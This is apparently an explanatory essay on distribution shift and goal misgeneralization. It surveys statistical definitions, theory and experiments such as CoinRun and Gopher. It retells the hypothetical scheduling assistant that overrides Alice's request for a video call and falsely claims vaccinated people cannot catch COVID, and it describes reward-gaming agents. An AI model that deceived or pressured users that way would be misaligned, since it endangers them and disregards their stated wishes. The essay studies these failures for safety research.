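# Distribution shift after deployment: how models trained on past data keep up obsolete behaviour when the world changes

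## The scheduling assistant and the meaning of distribution shift

Machine-learning models learn their behaviour from examples. In training, developers collect records of past cases, such as emails and the folder each one belonged in, and a learning procedure adjusts the model until its outputs match the records. Deployment is when people use the finished model on new cases. The training distribution is the range of situations the training data came from, including how often each occurred. A distribution shift is a difference between those situations and the ones in which the model is used.

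Some shift is nearly unavoidable, because the training data stops at a certain date and the world keeps changing. Often the shift is harmless. It causes harm when something that mattered to the right answer has changed and the model keeps up obsolete behaviour, meaning behaviour that was right under training conditions and continues after those conditions have ended. The COVID-19 pandemic changed many conditions within a few weeks, and *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) uses it as the setting for a short example about a scheduling assistant.

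### Alice, Bob and the restaurant

In the example, developers train an AI system before the pandemic to schedule the social life of a user called Alice, who tends to meet her friends at restaurants. In a typical exchange, Alice says she would love to catch up with Bob, the assistant offers a table at Thai Noodle the next day, and she accepts.

Two further dialogues take place during the pandemic and open with the same request. In the first, which is what the developers would want, the assistant asks whether Alice would like to meet in person or online, and it agrees to arrange the video call she asks for. In the second, the assistant offers Thai Noodle again. Alice says no and asks for a video call. The assistant replies that she has been missing the curry there and would enjoy that more. She says she would rather not get sick. The assistant tells her not to worry, falsely claiming that vaccinated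 people cannot catch COVID. Alice does not know the claim is false, and she gives in.

Shah and colleagues attribute the bad dialogue to what the assistant learned. The developers intended it to learn "schedule Alice's meetings where she prefers", but it learned "schedule Alice's meetings in restaurants". As long as Alice preferred restaurants, both led to the same bookings.

The assistant is a thought experiment, and nobody built or tested it. Shah and colleagues label the dialogues hypothetical and place them in a part of the paper that extrapolates from their experiments to more capable systems. Later works have retold the story without adding evidence. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (Gabriel, Manzini and colleagues, 2024) adds that the user falls ill. *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (Gipiškis, San Joaquin and colleagues, 2024), a catalogue for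 people who write safety standards, turns the assistant into a meeting chatbot and leaves out the vaccine, so the chatbot only tries to persuade the user that the restaurant is safe. The example helps define what would count as a failure of this kind, but tests on real systems would have to show whether present-day assistants behave this way.

### Covariate shift and concept shift

The usual vocabulary for changes of this sort comes from statistics. Moreno-Torres, Raeder and colleagues (2012), in *A unifying view on dataset shift in classification*, brought the scattered definitions together, and later papers mostly follow them. Write X for the input to a model and Y for the right answer. The probability of meeting a given pair of the two then splits into two factors:

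P(X, Y) = P(Y | X) × P(X)

P(X) is how often each input occurs. P(Y | X) is how likely each answer is to be right, given the input. Either factor can change without the other.

In a covariate shift, the inputs change in frequency or kind, but the right answer for each input stays the same. Suppose a program sorts social-media posts into pleased and displeased. In the spring of 2020, posts about lockdown and home schooling replace many of the posts about concerts and holidays, but a complaint about boredom still counts as displeased, as it did in 2019. *Adjusted Count Quantification Learning on Graphs* (2025) gives a similar example in which the training posts come from one platform and the test posts from another.

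In a concept shift, also called concept drift, the right answer for the same input changes. Suppose someone asks a program that gives advice on manners, "Should I shake hands with a new client?" In many countries, the right answer was yes in 2019 and no in April 2020.

Another kind of shift is label shift, in which the frequency of each answer changes but the inputs typical of it stay the same. For example, an illness may become more common without its symptoms changing. Label shift plays little part in Alice's case.

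Writers use these terms loosely. *Challenges in Benchmarking Stream Learning Algorithms with Real-world Data* (2020) points out that researchers who work on continuous streams of data often use "concept drift" for any change. Real changes also overlap. The textbook *Machine Learning Q and AI* describes a spam filter that faces new phishing schemes and new wording while the definition of spam is changing too.

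Concept shift is the more damaging of the two because it makes what the model has learned wrong. *Investigating the Robustness of Knowledge Tracing Models* (2025) notes that a model of this type tries to estimate P(Y | X), which is what changes under concept shift. *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (2023) calls concept shift the hardest kind for any system that generalises from examples. The change happens outside the learning procedure, and no model can be robust to arbitrary changes in the link between inputs and answers. Someone has to supply new information, such as newly labelled examples.

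### Which kind of shift Alice's case is

The answer depends on what the assistant's input contains.

Suppose first that the input is only the request, "meet Bob". The right answer was a restaurant before the pandemic and a video call during it. The input stayed the same but the right answer changed, so this is a concept shift.

Now suppose the input also records whether there is a pandemic. "Meet Bob, no pandemic" calls for a restaurant and "meet Bob, pandemic" calls for a video call. Alice would have wanted a video call in 2019 too if there had been a pandemic, so the rule linking inputs to answers has not changed. But an input that never used to occur now occurs every day, which makes this a covariate shift.

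Some invented numbers make the arithmetic visible. Say Alice wants a restaurant for 95% of her meetings in ordinary times and for 5% during a pandemic. Over any period,

P(restaurant | "meet Bob") = 0.95 × (share of requests made in ordinary times) + 0.05 × (share made during a pandemic)

In 2019 the shares are 1 and 0, and the result is 0.95. In April 2020 they are 0 and 1, and the result is 0.05. Alice's taste seems to reverse if you look only at requests and bookings, but the two percentages that describe it have not changed. *A generalized approach to label shift* (2025) makes the same point formally about the reverse relation, the inputs to expect given an answer. That relation can stay the same when the data include a further variable but appear to change when they omit it, because the variable has become more or less frequent.

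So whether the change is labelled "concept shift" or "covariate shift" depends as much on which columns the data include as on Alice. The two cases still differ in practice. If the input lacks the pandemic, no fixed rule can book a restaurant for "meet Bob" in one year and a video call for the identical request in the next. The best available reply is to ask a question, as the assistant does in the good dialogue. If the input includes the pandemic, a correct rule exists, but the training data contain no examples of the pandemic case, which makes "Meet Bob, pandemic" out-of-distribution. A common repair for covariate shift is to give extra weight to training examples that resemble the new cases, but that cannot work here because there are no such examples.

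The statistical terms do not fully explain the bad dialogue. Concept shift can account for the assistant's opening offer of Thai Noodle, but not for its response when Alice then says "please arrange a video call". She may never have said that during training, but its meaning and the right response to it were the same in 2019 as in 2020.

### Fixed features

Shah and colleagues call the absence of a pandemic a fixed feature, meaning a fact about the world that never varied during training. Their other examples are that there is no major world war, that clean water is cheap and relatively plentiful in developed countries, and that quantum computers have not replaced classical ones. There are always many such facts, and nobody writes them down, since a column of data with the same entry in every row looks useless.

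A model's behaviour can come to depend on a fixed feature without anyone noticing. "Book a restaurant" works only while restaurants are safe and open, but no training example could reveal that condition, because it always held. Most fixed features will never matter to most models. Advances in quantum computing, for example, should have little effect on an assistant that books tables. It is hard to know in advance which features will matter, and Shah and colleagues leave open how often a change in one leads to the failure they describe. They propose measuring this by varying such features at test time and counting how often the failure occurs.

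What is fixed also depends on which data one means. A modern language model has probably been trained on a good deal of text about the influenza of 1918, but it may have no examples of users accepting or refusing its bookings during a pandemic. This would explain how an assistant could describe a pandemic accurately and still have learned a habit that only suits a world without one.

Shah and colleagues also worry that, in a world with many powerful AI systems, a change in one fixed feature might cause a few of them to fail, which might push the world further from the conditions the systems were trained in and cause more to fail. They give no evidence for such a cascade, so it is best read as a conjecture.

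### Three failures behind one bad booking

An assistant that offers Alice a table at Thai Noodle in April 2020 may have any of three faults, and each needs a different fix.

The assistant may have outdated information. Perhaps it has no access to news, and everything in its record of Alice dates from 2019, so a restaurant is the best guess. Telling it what has changed fixes this, and if it has no other fault, it will switch to the video call as soon as Alice asks for one.

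The assistant may show capability misgeneralization, which means it acts incompetently in the new situation. It might agree to the video call and then send Bob a dead link, pick the wrong day, or repeatedly ask Alice who Bob is, so that they don't get a usable meeting either online or in person.

Alternatively, the model may act competently towards a goal other than the intended one, even though its training feedback was correct. This is called goal misgeneralization. The assistant in the bad dialogue is competent in a narrow sense, since it brings up a dish Alice likes and has an answer ready when she raises her health. Shah and colleagues also require that the model be capable of doing what was intended. If the assistant could not set up a video call, they would put the failure down to capability. By "goal" they mean only a task that the behaviour can be viewed as carrying out, so the system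 need not represent the goal internally or want anything.

The assistant's opening offer doesn't show whether it has outdated information or a wrong goal, since the words would be the same in both cases. The first useful evidence comes when Alice refuses. To be more certain, a tester could check the assistant's information and skill separately. Asking it whether there is a pandemic and how Alice would like to meet would rule out missing information if it answered correctly. The tester could also have it arrange a video call for someone else, with no restaurant involved. If the call works, the assistant hasn't lost the skill. If it passes both checks and still steers Alice towards Thai Noodle when arranging her meeting with Bob, the remaining explanation is a wrong goal.

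Shah and colleagues can fairly call the assistant's remark about vaccination a lie because they wrote the story. Someone who had only the transcript could not be so sure, since a model may also repeat a false claim about vaccines because it was misinformed by its training text. To find out, one could ask the assistant the same question in a setting where the answer has no bearing on its goal. If it answers correctly there but falsely to Alice, it is distorting the facts to steer her towards the restaurant.

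A competent assistant with the wrong goal can do more harm than an incompetent one. The incompetent assistant leaves Alice without a meeting, which she notices, while the other gets her to a restaurant during a pandemic and she believes she is safe.

### When the feedback itself is wrong

Goal misgeneralization is easy to confuse with specification gaming, an older and better-known problem in which a system satisfies the literal terms of its task without achieving what the designers meant. Gabriel and colleagues describe a well-known case from 2016 involving a boat-racing game. The designers wanted the agent to complete the course, but they gave it points for hitting targets along the way. The agent found a loop of targets and kept circling it to collect points. The points were the wrong measure, and this fault was visible during training.

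Alice's assistant would be a case of specification gaming if the developers had trained it by rewarding every restaurant booking, perhaps because restaurants paid a commission. It would then push restaurants because bookings earned reward, and it would have done so in 2019 as well, on any evening when Alice preferred to stay in. In the original story, the feedback was right, because Alice did want to go to Thai Noodle when she thanked the assistant for booking a table there.

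Developers who find specification gaming can try to correct the feedback, but Gabriel and colleagues say that correcting the training data cannot fix goal misgeneralization. This is true for Alice's assistant, since her record contains no mistakes to correct. They do list adding more varied examples among the possible remedies, but warn that it is hard to anticipate which kinds of variety will be needed.

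The border between specification gaming and goal misgeneralization is less clear in practice. Gipiškis and colleagues trace specification gaming to "misspecification or underspecification" of the task, while Shah and colleagues place underspecification, where several goals fit the same correct feedback, under goal misgeneralization. Shah and colleagues also describe a case they could not settle. InstructGPT, a language model that OpenAI fine-tuned on human preferences to be helpful, truthful and harmless, gave detailed advice on how to steal from a grocery store. If the people rating its answers had seen few harmful questions, the model may have learned "give an informative answer" from correct feedback. But the raters were told to put helpfulness first during training, so they may have preferred the harmful answer, in which case the feedback was at fault. Deciding between these explanations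 would require knowing what the raters rewarded, which can't be determined from the model's answer alone.

A case of distribution shift can also become a case of faulty feedback over time. If the developers retrain Alice's assistant in the summer of 2020 on the old bookings, with no dates attached, each "sounds great, thanks" from 2019 teaches it to answer "meet Bob" with a restaurant, which is now the wrong answer. The feedback is faulty for the assistant she is using now, even though it was correct when she gave it.

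## Theory: why past data cannot settle what to do in a new situation

Every booking Alice accepted in 2019 was correct. An assistant could reproduce all of them and still get her meetings wrong in 2020, because more than one rule fits those bookings.

Shah and colleagues describe the problem in ordinary machine learning terms. A model is a function with adjustable numbers, called parameters, that turns an input such as Alice's request into an output such as a booking. Training looks for parameters that do well on a scoring function, which measures performance on the training data. Trouble can arise when two settings of the parameters, θ₁ and θ₂, both score well but give different outputs on later cases. Developers then cannot use the score to choose between them. Which one they get depends on chance, such as the random numbers from which training starts, and on the learning procedure's inductive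 biases, its built-in tendency to favour some rules over others.

### Flights that fit two sets of preferences

Shah and colleagues give a small example in which an assistant books Alice's flights. It describes each flight by its cost, its number of stops and whether it flies at night, and looks for three weights that explain the flights she has picked before. Alice's true weights are −1 for each unit of cost, −5 for a stop and −3 for flying at night.

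Alice once chose a non-stop night flight costing 7 over a one-stop night flight costing 4 and a one-stop day flight costing 8. Her true weights give the three flights scores of −10, −12 and −13, so the one she took scores highest. It also scores highest under weights of 1 for cost, −5 for stops and 2 for night flying, which describe someone who likes expensive night flights and give scores of 9, 1 and 3. Both sets of weights also fit the other choice in her record. But they lead to different choices from a new list of flights, where an assistant with the mistaken weights books the worst flight by Alice's real preferences.

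The example illustrates two terms in the formal definition of goal misgeneralization. A model is "capable of" a task in some setting if developers can tune it to do the task well there much more quickly than they could teach the task from scratch. Tuning might mean rewording the model's instructions or training it on a little more data. The flight assistant is capable of picking the most expensive flight, since developers would only have to change the weights, but it is not capable of picking the journey with the fewest daytime flights, because none of its three features counts them. A model's behaviour is "consistent with a goal" if one can view it as doing the corresponding task well without further tuning. The same behaviour can be consistent with several goals.

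In these terms, goal misgeneralization occurs when a model in a new setting is capable of the intended task, but its behaviour is consistent only with some other goal. Shah and colleagues' definition of capability, which they call provisional, leaves open how quick the tuning has to be. A one-line instruction often gets a present-day language model to draft an invitation to a video call, so such models may easily meet the capability condition.

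Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, use a stricter definition of goal misgeneralization that does not involve tuning. An agent's goal misgeneralizes if the agent acts optimally for the training objective in every training situation, but in new situations acts optimally for a different objective and does very badly on the original one. They call a training environment ambiguous when the same behaviour is optimal for both objectives throughout it. They prove that if the environment is ambiguous, and the training method may return any agent that is optimal in training, it may return one whose goal misgeneralizes. The result gives no probability for this, so it would hold even for a method that returned such an agent once in a million runs.

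### Two hundred dinners and one phone call

A calculation with invented numbers shows how much a learner could infer from Alice's record. Suppose the record holds 200 meetings, all in restaurants and all to her liking. The learner considers two rules, "book a restaurant" (the restaurant rule) and "book what she prefers" (the preference rule). Before looking at the record, it assigns the restaurant rule three times the probability of the preference rule, perhaps because the restaurant rule is simpler. Each rule predicts the right booking 98% of the time.

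By Bayes' rule, the learner multiplies the prior odds by the ratio of the probabilities that the two rules gave to what happened. For a meeting at which Alice wanted a restaurant and went to one, that ratio is 0.98 / 0.98, which is 1. After 200 such meetings,

odds for the restaurant rule = 3 × 1²⁰⁰ = 3

The odds would still be 3 to 1 after two million meetings. More data of this kind can make the learner more certain that Alice will end up in a restaurant next week, but not more certain why.

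Now the data gain one exception, in which Alice had flu and asked to catch up with Bob by phone. This request had a probability of 0.98 under the preference rule and 0.02 under the restaurant rule, so the odds for the preference rule rise by a factor of 49. They were 1 to 3 and become 49 to 3, or about 16 to 1. A second exception like it would raise them to about 800 to 1.

The 94% from the calculation with two rules is too optimistic, because a third rule, "book a restaurant unless Alice has flu", also fits the record. The phone call supports this flu rule as much as it supports the preference rule. If the learner began by giving those two rules equal weight, the weights for restaurant, preference and flu go from 3 : 1 : 1 to 3 : 49 : 49. The preference rule's probability is then just under one half. In April 2020 Alice wants a video call, but because she is well, a learner following the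 flu rule books Thai Noodle.

To separate the two rules, the record needs an exception with a different cause, such as a friend who has moved abroad. A rule with both exceptions written in would still fit. But such a rule gets longer with each new exception, while the preference rule stays the same length, so a learner that favours short rules should adopt the preference rule if the exceptions are varied enough. Ngo, Chan and Mindermann (2022), in *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective*, suggest that something similar may happen in neural networks. A network may be able to represent "follow instructions" more simply than "follow instructions in English", in which case a bias towards simplicity favours the broader goal.

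Training, however, adjusts a network's many parameters a little at a time to improve an average score, rather than choosing among listed rules, and one phone call in 201 meetings hardly changes that average. An assistant that always books restaurants gets 200 of the 201 right, or 99.5%, and its developers may well be satisfied with that. An ideal reasoner would get the factor of 49 from the exception, but a network may get much less. Shah and colleagues report a game-playing agent that learned the wrong priority even though its training data contained the information needed to rule that priority out.

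### A bound on the error after a shift

Learning theory does offer guarantees about performance after a shift, on certain conditions. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2009), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, consider rules that sort inputs into two classes. They call the conditions of training the source and the conditions of use the target, and they prove that

target error ≤ source error + ½ × divergence + λ

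plus a term for sampling error, which shrinks as the samples grow.

The source error is how often the rule is wrong under training conditions. The divergence measures how much the inputs have changed. Any two rules that the learner could have chosen disagree on some fraction of source inputs and some fraction of target inputs, and the divergence is twice the largest gap between those two fractions across all pairs of rules. Estimating it requires only a sample of inputs from each period, not the right answers. The last term, λ, is the lowest sum of source and target error that any single available rule can reach. It is small if some rule does well under both sets of conditions.

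When the right answer to the same input changes, no rule does well both before and after the change, so λ is large. In the earlier example, Alice wants a restaurant for 95% of her meetings in ordinary times and for 5% in a pandemic. If the input is only "meet Bob", the answer "restaurant" has an error of 0.05 in 2019 and 0.95 in April 2020, while "video call" has errors of 0.95 and 0.05. Both total 1, so λ is 1. The divergence is 0 because the inputs are identical. The bound on the restaurant rule's error in April 2020 is therefore 0.05 + 0 + 1 = 1.05, which is uninformative because an error rate cannot exceed 1.

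Recording the pandemic in the input makes λ smaller, but the bound still guarantees nothing. The rule "restaurant, or a video call if there is a pandemic" has an error of 0.05 in both periods, which lowers λ to 0.10. However, this rule and "always a restaurant" agree on every input from 2019 and disagree on every input from April 2020, so the divergence is 2, its highest possible value, and the bound is 0.05 + 1 + 0.10 = 1.15. The bound is the same for both rules because they have the same source error, although in April 2020 one of them will be wrong 5% of the time and the other 95%.

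Ben-David and colleagues had milder changes in mind. Another of their bounds has a term for the difference between the right answers in source and target, which they expect to be small in practice. Their example is a spam filter that moves to a new user, and they assume that people generally agree about what is spam.

A bound that gives no assurance does not show that the task is hopeless, since a better method might still succeed. But *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* (Ben-David, Luu and colleagues, 2010) proves a limit that applies to every learning method. Without labelled examples from the new conditions, neither a small divergence nor a small λ is enough by itself to guarantee success, even when the right answer to each input has stayed the same.

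In one of their examples, the inputs lie along a line like the marks on a ruler. The training inputs are at the odd marks, where the right answer is always "no", and the later inputs are at the even marks, where it is always "yes". No input occurs in both sets, so no right answer has changed. The learner may only use rules that cut the line at one point, and any such rule splits both sets in nearly the same proportions. Yet a rule that is perfect on the training inputs is wrong on almost all the later ones.

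These are worst-case results, and the same paper acknowledges that adaptation clearly works in practice. But without new examples from Alice, her assistant's developers have to rely on an assumption that nobody can check against the old data.

### Models that pass the same test and behave differently

Developers usually test a model on a random sample of their data that they kept out of training. This catches a model that has merely memorised its examples. But the test data come from the same period as the training data, so two rules that agree throughout that period get the same result. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training procedure underspecified if it can return many different models that do about equally well on such a test.

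D'Amour and colleagues give an example from epidemic forecasting. In a standard model, β is the rate at which infected people pass on the disease and D is the number of days they stay infectious. In the early weeks, when almost everybody is still susceptible, infections grow at the rate β − 1/D, and we can estimate only this difference from the case counts. For example, β = 0.3 with D = 10 gives a growth rate of 0.2 a day, and so does β = 0.7 with D = 2. But about 30% of the population is infected at the peak of the first epidemic, compared with under 5% in the second. In their simulations, models that fitted the early data identically predicted peaks that were orders of magnitude apart, depending on the initial value of D used in the fitting procedure. Epidemiologists deal with this by using outside knowledge, such as studies of how long patients remain infectious.

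The same group trained 50 copies of an image classifier that differed only in their random seed, the number that fixes the chance elements of training. On ordinary test images, the copies averaged 75.9% accuracy, with a standard deviation of about 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions of the images, they averaged 19.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points, and a copy's accuracy on the ordinary images was a poor guide to its accuracy on the pixelated ones. This wider spread indicates underspecification, but it is small compared with the 56-point drop in average accuracy, so most of the loss was common to all 50 copies.

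A closer parallel to Alice's two rules comes from BERT, an early language model. D'Amour and colleagues made 100 versions of it that were about equally good at judging how similar two sentences are. The versions differed in how much they relied on a shortcut, the association between professions and gender. The correlation between a version's associations and the real share of women in each profession ranged from 0.3 to 0.7.

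D'Amour and colleagues distinguish underspecification from failures in which the wrong rule fits the training data best. In their example of such a failure, a skin-cancer classifier relied on the ink marks doctors had drawn around suspicious lesions. The marks did help predict the diagnosis, so any model that made the best use of those pictures would have relied on them.

Developers could train a scheduling assistant ten times with different seeds to test whether the training data determine its behaviour in a new situation. If some copies arranged a video call while others kept trying to arrange a restaurant meeting, the data did not determine the choice. If all ten kept trying to arrange the restaurant meeting, the cause could be either the data or an inductive bias that all the copies share.

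### What an adaptable agent must have learned

An assistant that coped with every change would have to know more than which bookings went with which requests. Richens and Everitt (2024) prove a version of this claim in *Robust agents learn causal world models*. Their agent receives a description of a change, such as "restaurants have closed", and has to act well without further training. Its regret is how far it falls short of the best possible performance. They show that if an agent's regret is low for a large enough set of changes, an observer can reconstruct an approximate causal model of the environment from the agent's decisions alone. A causal model records which things influence which others, and how strongly, so it can be used to work out the effects of a change. The reconstructed model is exact when regret is zero, and for small regret its error grows in proportion to the regret.

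The proof relies on finding the points at which the agent's decision switches. Suppose Alice's assistant is told that there is a pandemic with probability p and is asked to make one booking. With the same 95% and 5% as before, the best booking switches to a video call when p passes 0.5. If she still wanted restaurants for 20% of meetings in a pandemic, it would switch at 0.6. So an observer who knows how often she wants restaurants in ordinary times can use the switching point to calculate how often she wants them in a pandemic. Richens and Everitt apply this idea to many mixtures of changes and recover all the influences that affect the agent's success.

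Past records are rarely enough to learn such a model. Suppose Alice tends to be cheerful on days when she eats out. Eating out may cheer her up, or she may go out when she is already cheerful. Both explanations fit the same records, and their predictions differ only when the restaurants close. Richens and Everitt point out that one generally cannot tell cause from effect in such a case without intervening or making further assumptions.

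The theorem makes strong assumptions. The agent must cope with interventions on every variable in the environment, far more than a scheduling assistant would be expected to handle. At least one change must alter the best decision, and the proof excludes a negligible set of finely balanced environments. The agent's decisions must not affect the environment, so the theorem suits a classifier better than an assistant whose bookings could make someone ill. Richens and Everitt expect that this last restriction could be dropped, and *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (2026) credits Ceriscioli and Mohan with removing it in 2025 for sequential decisions.

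The agent also knows which change has occurred, whereas Alice's assistant might have to find out. Richens and Everitt answer that knowing this makes the task easier, so an agent that copes without the information must have learned at least as much as one that has it.

For Alice, the theorem's most important assumption is that the agent's goal is given and fixed. Friedl and colleagues, including Richens and Everitt, observe that an agent may instead learn a goal that matches the training objective during training but departs from it afterwards. The theorem therefore covers an agent's skill at pursuing a goal but not which goal it pursues. An assistant with an excellent causal model of epidemics and social life could use that model to predict that Alice will object to Thai Noodle, and to find the argument most likely to overcome her objection.

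### Testing the scheduler argument

The restaurant goal could survive training only if it almost always matched Alice's preference in the data. Shah and colleagues write only that she "tended" to meet her friends in restaurants, and a real record would probably include a few walks and phone calls. A company would also train its assistant on many users, and "book a restaurant" would score badly with those who dislike restaurants.

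But "book whatever this user usually books" would score well with nearly all of these users, and it would still send Alice to Thai Noodle in April 2020. Adding users rules out the crude form of the wrong rule but not the form based on habit. The evidence against habit comes from examples in which a user asked for something they didn't usually ask for and the assistant scored well by arranging it.

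Such examples are even more relevant to the later part of the dialogue, where the assistant argues with Alice. If users in the training data sometimes turned down a suggestion, and giving way scored better than arguing, then training would have penalized persistence. If no user ever turned one down, the data provide no evidence about whether the assistant should argue or give way.

Even then, a habit of offering restaurants would not by itself produce a false claim about vaccines. The assistant would also have to plan, choosing its words by their likely effect on where Alice ends up. Ngo and colleagues illustrate planning with a system that has one learned part for predicting the results of actions and another for rating those results. Better predictions usually make such a system less prone to incompetent mistakes, but if the ratings are wrong, they also make it more effective at reaching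 the wrong result. Ngo and colleagues left open how far the networks of their day planned in this way, so expecting the lie requires assuming that the assistant plans, which the 200 dinners do not show.

The argument also depends on the learner having no strong prior leaning towards serving people's preferences, which is open to objection. A modern assistant starts from a language model trained on text about epidemics, postponed weddings and dinners that moved online. Developers have usually also trained it to follow instructions before it is given anyone's calendar. This training can carry over to situations quite different from the training examples. Ngo and colleagues cite InstructGPT, which learned to follow instructions in English and then also followed them in French, and take this as a sign that it had learned a general form of obedience.

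They reply that knowing what people want does not determine which goal a model pursues. The training algorithm selects for low error on the training data and for whatever its inductive biases favour, such as simplicity. It does not separately select for the goal the developers intended, and the model does not choose a goal by consulting its knowledge. In Shah and colleagues' example, likewise, the assistant may know that Alice prefers video calls and still book the restaurant.

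The reply shows that a model can know what the user wants without having that as its goal, but not that this happens often. Training on a wide range of text could still make the intended goal more likely, because a model that can already represent "what the user wants" has less to learn before it can act on it. If a learner starts with odds of 20 to 1 in favour of serving preferences, the 200 uninformative dinners leave those odds unchanged. Only experiments can show how strongly a particular model favours the intended goal at the start, and whether further training on a narrow task weakens that tendency.

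## Experiments with trained agents that pursue the wrong goal

Most experiments on this question use simple games, in which researchers can change one fact about the world and leave the rest as it was. The agents usually learn by reinforcement learning. After an agent acts, the game returns a number called the reward, and training makes actions that led to more reward more likely. Because the researchers write the reward rule themselves, they can be sure that the feedback was correct, which is much harder to establish for a product trained on people's ratings.

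### A coin that never moved

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) published the first demonstrations in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. The best known uses CoinRun, a platform game in which the agent starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The coin is worth 10 points, and nothing else scores. A program generated 100,000 different training levels, so the agent could not rely on memorised routes, but the coin was always at the far right, next to a wall.

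At test time, the coin could be anywhere. The agent still dodged the enemies and cleared the obstacles, but it generally ignored the coin and carried on to the end of the level. "Get the coin" and "go right" had earned the same reward throughout training, just as the restaurant rule and the preference rule fitted all of Alice's bookings.

Langosco and colleagues then trained more agents with the coin placed at random in some of the levels. Doing this in just 2% of levels greatly reduced the failure, and higher percentages reduced it further. This is encouraging, but 2% of 100,000 levels is 2,000 counterexamples, all of the same kind as the test levels.

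In their own version of the experiment, Shah and colleagues varied the range of positions where the coin could appear in training. Agents trained with the coin anywhere in the rightmost fifth of the level later found it wherever it was placed, so the training positions did not have to include all the test positions.

An agent that runs to the right will sometimes hit the coin by accident, so both groups worked out how often an agent would collect a coin it could not see. In Shah and colleagues' tests, the agent trained with a fixed coin scored almost the same whether the coin was visible or not. Langosco and colleagues' agent missed the coin a little less often than expected by chance, so it may have kept a slight tendency to seek it.

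The agent might have learned "go to the wall" rather than "go right", since both rules fit what it did. To test this, Langosco and colleagues let the agent pass through the end wall, and it ran straight through all 114 times it got there.

The agent's network, however, has two parts. The actor chooses the moves, and the critic estimates how much reward is still to come. These estimates guide the actor's training. The critic's estimate was highest just before the wall, and having a coin in view made no discernible difference. The critic had therefore learned to associate the wall with reward, although the actor had learned to go right.

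### Mazes, keys and chests

Langosco and colleagues also trained an agent to find cheese in a maze. The original game puts the cheese in a random place, but they fixed it in the upper right corner for training. When they moved the cheese for the test, the agent went to the corner anyway.

Adding some variety to training helped less here than in CoinRun. The cheese could appear anywhere within a small region around the corner, and this region was gradually enlarged. Performance in fully random mazes improved as the region grew, but the agent kept using location as a cue until the region was quite large. The amount of variety needed to fix the problem evidently differs between environments.

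In another maze, the agent was trained to reach a yellow diagonal line in a random position. In the test, it could choose between a yellow gem and a red line, and it chose the gem in 89% of 102 trials, not counting those in which it had to cross the red line to reach the gem. The training reward did not distinguish between colour and shape, so whether this choice was a mistake depends on what the developers wanted.

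How prominent a cue is in the input can affect which rule an agent learns. In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, a 2025 paper on a training remedy, agents had to find cheese but could learn to seek a dish instead. Under ordinary training, they made this mistake significantly more often when several input channels marked the dish's position and only one marked the cheese's.

The last of Langosco and colleagues' games involves keys and chests. Opening a chest earns a reward and uses up a key, but picking up a key earns nothing. Training levels had twice as many chests as keys, so every key was worth having, while test levels had twice as many keys as chests. In the test, the agent routinely went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, although half the keys were useless. Sometimes it spent the rest of the game trying to reach the pictures of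 keys in the corner of the screen, which only showed the keys it was already carrying.

The number of keys was never a perfect proxy for reward, unlike the coin's position in CoinRun. The shift was also milder, since the test kept the same objects and rules and changed only the relative numbers of the objects.

### Agents that change their own situation

In the experiments so far, the researchers changed the world between training and test. Shah and colleagues built two games in which the agent's own actions cause the shift.

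The first experiment uses a grid with five monsters, five shields and five apples. The agent gains a point for each apple and loses one for each collision with a monster, unless it has a shield, in which case the monster and the shield both disappear. The best plan is to focus on shields while monsters remain and on apples afterwards. Shah and colleagues trained some agents on games of 25 steps, during which monsters were almost always present, and tested them on games of 200 steps. These agents often destroyed all the monsters and then kept collecting shields, so they collected fewer apples than agents trained on the full 200 steps. Agents trained on 100 steps did almost as well as those trained on 200.

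This is the game in which the training data contained enough information to rule out the wrong priority. Even the agents trained on short games had received rewards for eating some apples, but never for shields. They did shift towards apples once the monsters had gone, but not far enough.

In the second game, the agent earns a point for each tree it chops down, and it keeps learning for as long as it plays. There is room for ten trees. When some are missing, the chance that a new one appears is

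0.3 × log(1 + number of trees) / log(11)

which is about 0.29 with nine trees standing and 0.09 with one. With none, the chance is one in a million.

At first the agent was so bad at chopping trees that chopping faster always increased its reward. Once it became good at chopping, it cut down every tree in most copies of the game, and its reward stayed near zero for a long time. The trees eventually grew back, and the agent learned to leave them mostly alone when six or fewer were left. When Shah and colleagues made it impossible for trees to grow back once all of them were gone, neither the trees nor the agent's reward recovered.

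The researchers describe the agent as having learned "chop as fast as possible" instead of "chop sustainably". It is just as natural to say that the agent lacked information, because it had not yet experienced what happens when trees run out. Either way, the game gives us a reason not to rely too heavily on an assistant correcting itself as it keeps learning, because that works only if the mistake can be undone. If Alice's assistant books her a restaurant by mistake, it can learn from her complaint, but that is too late if she has already caught the virus there.

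### "What's 6?"

One of Shah and colleagues' examples uses a language model without reinforcement learning. They gave Gopher, a 280-billion-parameter model that DeepMind described in 2021, a prompt with ten short dialogues about arithmetic. In each, a user asks for the value of an expression with two unknowns, such as *j* + *o* − 6, and the computer asks for each unknown in turn before answering.

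Gopher generally asked the right number of questions when given new expressions with one or three unknowns. When an expression had no unknowns, it tended to ask a question anyway. Given 6 + 2, it asked "What's 6?", and after the user replied "6", it answered 8. Shah and colleagues describe its goal as asking at least one question before giving an answer.

The prompt also said that the computer gives the value once it knows all the variables, but Gopher followed the pattern in the ten dialogues instead. An assistant is in a similar position if its prompt lists Alice's past bookings and tells it to follow her wishes. However, the harm in Gopher's case was one unnecessary question, and its arithmetic was also imperfect. In one dialogue, it was told that *u* is −4 and gave the value of 6 + *u* as −4. Later models may well not make this mistake.

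### Following a partner that leads the wrong way

The experiment closest to Alice's story uses an agent that another research team had already built. The agent moves around a three-dimensional world with obstacles and has to visit coloured spheres in a certain order, which changes from game to game. It earns a reward for visiting the correct next sphere and a penalty for visiting a wrong one. In training, the agent often played alongside a scripted bot that knew the order and followed it. The bot left partway through, and the agent had to continue from memory. The agent received no reward for following the bot, but doing so was an easy way to learn the order.

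Shah and colleagues replaced this bot with one that always goes to a wrong sphere. The agent kept following the new bot despite repeated penalties and scored far worse than an agent moving at random. Its input included its past rewards, so it had evidence that something was wrong. The researchers would have liked the agent to notice the first penalty, stop following the bot and work out the order for itself.

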